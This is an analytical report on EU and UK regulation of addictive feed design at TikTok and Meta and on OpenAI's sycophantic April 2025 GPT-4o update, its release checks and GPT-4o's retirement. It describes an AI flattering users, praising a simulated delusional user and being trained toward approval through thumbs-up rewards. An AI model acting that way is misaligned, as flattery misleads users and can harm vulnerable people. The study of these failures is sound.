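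The findings against Meta are similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names the same four features and says that Meta ignored information about minors' use at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to compulsive use. In the Commission's view, teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits Meta sets for them by default, and parental controls work only for parents with the time and skill to learn them. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

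Meta replied that the findings "don't accurately take into account the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", in a statement carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). That is a partial answer at best, because the findings also cover adults and the Commission says the protections for teenagers do not work. Meta could respond to that criticism with experiments showing that they do work.

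The Commission's evidence also has a gap, because its announcement of the Meta findings gave no estimate of how much compulsive use would fall if infinite scroll were off by default. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the findings as "contestable" and the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA does not ban infinite scroll, so the Commission has to derive a particular redesign from a general duty to reduce risk effectively, and Meta may argue that another measure would work equally well.

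In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warned that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage users' mental health. According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and one said that the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

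As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have made a final decision against either company on addictive design or rabbit holes. TikTok and Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and either could still offer commitments, as TikTok did over the rewards. Preliminary findings do not oblige them to change anything, so they can keep the features in the meantime, and delay harms them much less than it would have with TikTok Lite.

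Some critics would prefer general rules to individual cases. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) draws on Amnesty International's research with young people and bereaved parents to call for binding design requirements. The planned EU Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give people effective controls for turning off autoplay and infinite scroll. Such controls would help most if they were on by default, since fewer than 1% of Instagram's users hid like counts when Meta made it optional.

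### The British duty to reassess

The United Kingdom has a similar requirement with a different trigger. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a company must carry out a further risk assessment before it makes a significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation. The duty applies to services of all sizes that let users share content with each other. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

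Under the British test, a company first considers the size of the change, whereas under the DSA it first considers the likely effect on risk. This makes the British duty to assess risk harder to avoid. TikTok could argue that its rewards carried little risk, but it could hardly have argued that paying people to watch videos was an insignificant change to the service.

The British assessment covers fewer kinds of harm, however. For adults, companies have to assess the risk from illegal content. If TikTok had launched its rewards for adults in Britain, it would probably have had to consider whether they would spread illegal videos, but not whether they would make the app harder to stop using. Companies have broader duties for services that children are likely to use. They have to consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay, the Act's own example. But the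 Act mainly covers harm from content, so lost sleep matters mainly when children spend the extra hours watching something harmful.

Neither law requires the regulator to approve the assessment before launch. Parliament left "significant" undefined, and Ofcom's guidance cannot settle every case. For example, changing one number in a ranking formula may or may not be a significant change, depending on the number.

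### Small changes and company-written reports

Many of the most important changes to feeds have been small or invisible. When Facebook decided in 2017 to count an angry reaction as five likes, it added no new button, so a company might argue that such a change is not a new "functionality" under the DSA. A series of small changes is even harder to catch. If each adds slightly to compulsive use, none may be critical on its own, and only the yearly assessment would cover their combined effect.

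The yearly assessments do not look strong enough for that job. The companies write them and have had little guidance. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025 and found that, apart from Facebook and Instagram, each used a different approach. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) likewise describes methods for assessing systemic risk under the Act as missing. Without a common method, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure but has little basis for saying it was good enough.

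Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok's 2025 report gave a single set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Readers cannot tell whether the safeguards reduced compulsive use or only reduced dangerous challenges enough to lower the category's rating.

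The evidence for the lower rating also fits the problem poorly. TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes spaces out similar videos that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in quantity. To support its rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals do nothing about long runs of permitted videos like those in the New York teenager's feed. TikTok does not say how much repetition it allows, and it reports how many people adopted its well-being tools but not what the tools achieved.

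Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed account of how TikTok limits repetition could help people evade the limits, and a company that had to publish every experiment might run fewer. The Commission can also demand internal data, and it relied on such data in its findings against both companies, so regulators know more than the public. But outside researchers find many of the weaknesses in these reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the board of EU and national regulators to draw on their work and examine the companies' claims more critically. These researchers get the information late. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, dates the first published assessments to about the end of 2024, more than a year after TikTok's duties began.

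TikTok could publish an experiment's results without revealing its formula. It could say, for example, how often users with and without the spacing safeguard received five videos in a row about sadness, and whether the safeguard changed how long they stayed on the app at night. Its US backtest showed that it can make such comparisons. Isola found little in the 2025 report about what the feed showed people after they watched a first video on such a subject, or whether those sequences kept them watching longer.

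## The ChatGPT update OpenAI rolled back in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem from 2 May, describes in some detail how the company trained and tested the update, and why it went ahead although some of its own testers had doubts.

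### From launch to rollback

OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback.

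Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) described a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick, an idea ChatGPT called genius and worth a $30,000 investment. Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

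Many of these users were baiting the chatbot, so their screenshots show what it would agree to but not how often it did so in ordinary use. Some replies were still worrying. When one user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust, and it would presumably have said much the same to someone who really had them. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

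Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should have it later that day.

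OpenAI said that users now had a version with more balanced behaviour. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore ended the worst of the sycophancy but left a milder form of it.

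This also makes the harm from the April update hard to isolate. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These crises happened over a much longer period than the few days the update was live, so the versions before and after it probably matter more.

### User ratings as a reward signal

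OpenAI trains its updates partly with reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The company also sets the weight of each signal, much as Facebook decided how much a comment counted in its feed.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

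An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs-up signal, the total for each reply is

total = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs-up

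| Weight on thumbs-up | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes one third, training favours flattery. The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can fail together. If a team added two signals with the same preference for flattery, each with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply would win when the team tested either signal alone but lose when it combined them. OpenAI similarly tests many small training changes independently and then merges them into one model. It said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

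Another change concerned memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Meta's team for AI characters did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups, partly because users may give a thumbs-up only because the response complimented them, whereas a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

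In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the ratings in this way before, although it had collected them for years. But according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on another kind of user approval. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization" (LUPO).

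Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models and pick the one they prefer. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make it unsafe. OpenAI therefore added the thumbs-up signal to a model it had already trained to win users' approval. That earlier training may explain why the March version was sycophantic too.

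The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent one that reflected badly on its own training. But it is incomplete. OpenAI called it an "early assessment", and the post-mortem includes no comparison with a version trained without the new ratings signal, which would show how much of the problem came from the ratings and how much from the update's other changes.

### The checks before release

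Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner HH. OpenAI's release process had four main parts:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on stored prompts | Generally good |
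| Expert testing | How the model behaved in long hands-on sessions | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Requests from malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in a small group of users | Users liked it |

For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and uses red teams from inside and outside the company.

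The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. A sycophantic model can harm a user who only wants advice. OpenAI also had tests for some kinds of misbehaviour, including hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

OpenAI calls the expert testing a "vibe check". Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful, partly to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. OpenAI describes this step before the A/B test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries place it afterwards. The order matters because testers who object after an A/B test are objecting to a version that already has good results with real users.

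The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether users liked it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. Meta had found a training error through an A/B test of its twelfth character model because the error made people use the characters less. The error in ChatGPT made the product more popular with the people in the test, so it improved the results.

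Many people disliked the update once everyone had it. One likely reason this didn't show up in the A/B test is that a person in a test sees one warm reply at a time and may enjoy it. The pattern becomes obvious when people compare screenshots or deliberately pitch the model a terrible idea. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from the rest.

### Why OpenAI launched it

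OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although the Model Spec already told the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in March 2025 in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though some colleagues thought it too small and not rigorous enough.

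Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. Three employees told the reporters the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but expressed only vague unease in their formal feedback. In that case, the people deciding on the launch could have learned much more by asking the testers.

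OpenAI described the decision to launch the update as a choice between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it because of the positive signals from users in the A/B test, and a week later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The choice to launch despite testers' unease was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. A company that stopped every launch because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little, and testers' tastes can differ from users'. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said after the rollback that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality and found it useful for brainstorming. A bad update is also much easier to withdraw than a bad drug or car.

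Still, OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and tested the suspicion. Suppose the old version would endorse 20% of plainly bad business ideas and the new one 40%. By the formula used earlier for survey sizes, about 80 prompts for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a small rise in compulsive use can take more than a thousand times as many survey answers. Testing a chatbot's behaviour takes far less work than measuring its effects on people, and in this case it would probably have been enough.

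Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. That was a mistake, but giving the testers a veto would not have fully fixed this. The March version was also sycophantic and also reached users, so expert testing alone had apparently not been enough to stop the problem then.

### The figures for daily return

OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the A/B measures in its post-mortem but gave no figures for them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users who had HH preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun to track usage closely in early 2023, which was controversial among researchers who did not see why it mattered.

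The Wall Street Journal's sources described the same interest in growth, saying that OpenAI displayed daily user numbers on internal dashboards and promoted GPT-4o's contribution to them at staff meetings. One person who had worked on the model called the increase in engagement a "'wow' bump". That person was describing training on user signals in general, so the remark does not show how much the April update added to engagement.

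OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said it also pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

None of this proves that OpenAI launched the update to increase daily use. The preference scores and the return rate both favoured HH, so managers would probably have made the same decision from either one alone. The quick rollback also suggests that there were limits to what the company would accept to keep the extra use, although by then public ridicule had made keeping the update damaging.

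### The promised changes

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec
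- give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, let volunteers try a version before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

In its first statement it had also said that it would change how it used feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Within about three months, OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied its next main model in August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, so GPT-4o evidently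 still had a lot of room for improvement after the rollback.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is sensible, but it carries the same risk as training on thumbs-ups, because a model can learn to score well without becoming more honest. OpenAI does not explain whether it used the same grader for training and testing. VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it, and that later models would flatter more skilfully. A score based on obvious flattery could miss this more skilful kind. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that small fixes would be enough and thought a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

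**Grounds for blocking a launch.** In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania to the safety review it runs before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both new models did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the offline test for emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational model, also appeared to do worse in the A/B test, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released both models in November and said it was investigating.

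OpenAI had promised to consider such problems formally, not to block every model that did slightly worse, so this release did not break the promise. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version, and the offline test used deliberately difficult conversations. But OpenAI did not state how large a decline would have stopped the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether this check would ever block one.

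OpenAI also said that its A/B test results had wide error bars because bad replies were rare and the tests were small, and that it would get more precise figures after launch. A larger or longer A/B test would have provided them before launch. If, hypothetically, bad replies rose from 0.10% to 0.12% of replies on sensitive subjects, a test would need about 430,000 replies on those subjects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more if many came from the same people. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and an AI model can grade the replies automatically.

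OpenAI put later models through harder tests. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it began simulating long conversations in which a difficult user responds to what the model has just written. In the results OpenAI published at launch, the new model scored 0.992 for emotional reliance, up from 0.952 for the previous one, but its mental health score slipped from 1.000 to 0.985. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, introduced with that model in September 2026, which check whether a model behaves as people intend and which it must pass before staff can use it widely. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month over its results in alignment tests of honesty and of asking permission before acting, rather than over engagement.

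**Early testers and announcements.** OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Such feedback is useful, but partners who try a model on their own work may not notice how it affects a lonely person who talks to it every night. OpenAI has become more open about changes of tone. It announced GPT-5.3 Instant as an update to conversational style in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and it disclosed GPT-5.1's weaker results on the day of release.

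OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. But in October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In early December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. He told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and wrote that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and could therefore make ChatGPT warmer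 "without it becoming overly agreeable".

That may be true. By then OpenAI had a sycophancy test, a test for emotional reliance and the experience of one public failure, none of which it had in April. Without user feedback, a company would also struggle to learn that its chatbot is preachy or unhelpful. But the memo set goals for popularity, and no matching limit on sycophancy appears in the published accounts. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it, although the Journal did not report that their concerns were about safety.

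In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and had it draw more on what ChatGPT knows about each user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that the changes could increase people's reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company ran its simulated mental health conversations on this model before release. Those conversations can show how the model treats a person who is becoming attached to it, but measuring whether greater personalisation makes more people attached would require comparing real users with and without it over months.

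## The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

After the April 2025 rollback, an earlier version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another three months. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. By then GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Many people had built it into their work, and some thought of it as a friend.

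Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

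On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Organisations on its business and education plans could keep using the model in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### OpenAI's reasons

In the retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

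ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if the 0.1% figure refers to weekly users, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day. The share was low partly because free users could not choose the model. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

The notice does not give safety as a reason. But in its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". OpenAI had therefore restored a model it considered worse in this respect, because subscribers preferred it. A wish to spare attached users a painful loss would not easily explain why only paying users got the model back.

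### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had named their chatbot and believed it existed only in this model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user, who worked with it as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

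Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them. Nearly 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% |
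| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, all using the movement's own hashtag, so they document committed protesters' arguments well but are poor evidence of what most GPT-4o users felt. Some objections also concerned accessibility, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported.

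Many people objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of other posts, though only 31 posts used such words. A subscription does not normally entitle anyone to keep one version of a product for ever, but people who have built their work around it have a reasonable claim to a warning. More notice would have solved much of the business owner's problem, but it would have helped the person who had lost Rui less.

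*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This is plausible for some users, but it is not an adequate general answer to the protests, because a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint about a popular chatbot as a symptom of attachment. Many of the complaints were about the quality of GPT-5's replies, and OpenAI accepted some of them when it redesigned later models.

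### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its researchers and a team at the MIT Media Lab had studied attachment to ChatGPT and published two linked papers in March and April 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names, without any human reading them. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared very heavy users with a random sample of other voice users.

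Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier for emotional use, but a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. The team also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users and other users were both somewhat sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress about them. OpenAI therefore had some warning, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, that a change of personality could upset people.

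The second study was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished had been assigned at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation:

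| | Any topic | Personal topics | Non-personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Voice with a neutral, professional manner | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Voice with a more engaging manner | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The differences between the randomised conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower for emotional dependence, on a five-point scale, than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own. The trial does not straightforwardly support the idea that a warmer chatbot makes people more dependent.

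The adjustment for time complicates these results because the assigned condition affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which could make text look worse than it is, even though the original assignment was random.

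People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so heavy use may have been a cause of loneliness or a result of it. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but something that happened during the month could still have made people both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. Phang and colleagues found that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. This suggests that a product's design can help turn people into heavy users, whatever effect heavy use then has on them.

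Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of holidays or the season. More than 60% of those recruited did not finish. If people who felt worse were more likely to leave some conditions than others, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Most of those who finished had never used a companion chatbot, and their average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5.

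OpenAI also couldn't have used the trial to decide whether to withdraw GPT-4o, because every participant used GPT-4o. That decision required comparing people who kept the model with people who moved to its replacement.

### How many people showed signs of reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of reliance and crisis (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The right-hand column applies these percentages to 800 million users, the approximate total in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

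| Sign in a person's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these conditions, since people in distress may turn to it for help.

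OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions, with advice from clinicians, and searching real conversations for matches. Such conversations are so rare that small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If 100 in every 100,000 people had a worrying attachment, and the system found 80 of them but wrongly flagged 70 others, it would report 150 people, or 0.15%, and nearly half would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates might change materially. Clinicians judging the chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

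OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare replies from GPT-4o with those from an updated GPT-5. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers. This is the most direct published evidence that GPT-4o was worse than its successor, but it covers only the models' replies, and nobody has published a comparison of how their users fared.

### Emotional reliance as a release test

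In October 2025, OpenAI added an emotional-reliance test to its pre-release checks, too late for the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that August. An automated grader compares replies with the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. When OpenAI ran the test on the GPT-5 version of 15 August, a week after the switch, only about half of the replies passed. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so failures would have been much rarer in ordinary use.

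These are the scores of OpenAI's everyday chat models on that test and in the simulated conversations it introduced later, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Fixed conversations, November 2025 | Simulated conversations, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.688 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 0.992 |
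| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.963 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. OpenAI's figures show the August version's score on fixed conversations rising from about 0.5 in October's results to 0.688 in November's, although the model was the same.

The share of replies that broke the policy rose from 0.5% with GPT-5.3 to 3.7% with GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI reported that the change was not statistically significant. By the formula used earlier for surveys, about 310 independent replies from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so the real number would be higher, but OpenAI can generate simulated conversations easily. A test that cannot confirm a rise of about sevenfold is too small to be much use as a release gate. However, OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable replies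 during online experiments with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* of September 2026 includes a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18, on which OpenAI says the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health measures cover only whether the model broke a policy, a limit all these tests share. A chatbot could give kind and sensible replies, pass every time, and still become the only one a lonely person talks to.

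### The lawsuits

Families and users have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to foster psychological dependence and cut short its safety testing to launch ahead of Google. Plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed that November, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI denies causing the boy's death, and argued in its court response that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

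A court has since brought together a number of mental health cases in a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. Separately from its legal defence, OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and listed long conversations among the weaknesses it was working on.

The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI knew of the general risk. In a 2024 report quoted in AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024), the company wrote that ChatGPT's ability to remember personal details created "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". This does not prove that OpenAI ignored the risk, and the claim about shortened testing depends on internal records of what the company tested and when.

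### Withdrawing a product people are attached to

Rollback is usually the safe choice when a product may be causing harm, but the people most at risk from keeping GPT-4o were probably also among those most hurt by losing it. Their distress does not show whether the model was good for them, because people may grieve the loss of either real support or a habit they could not control. Lai notes that users of the companion app Replika reacted similarly in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play and some described the change as a death.

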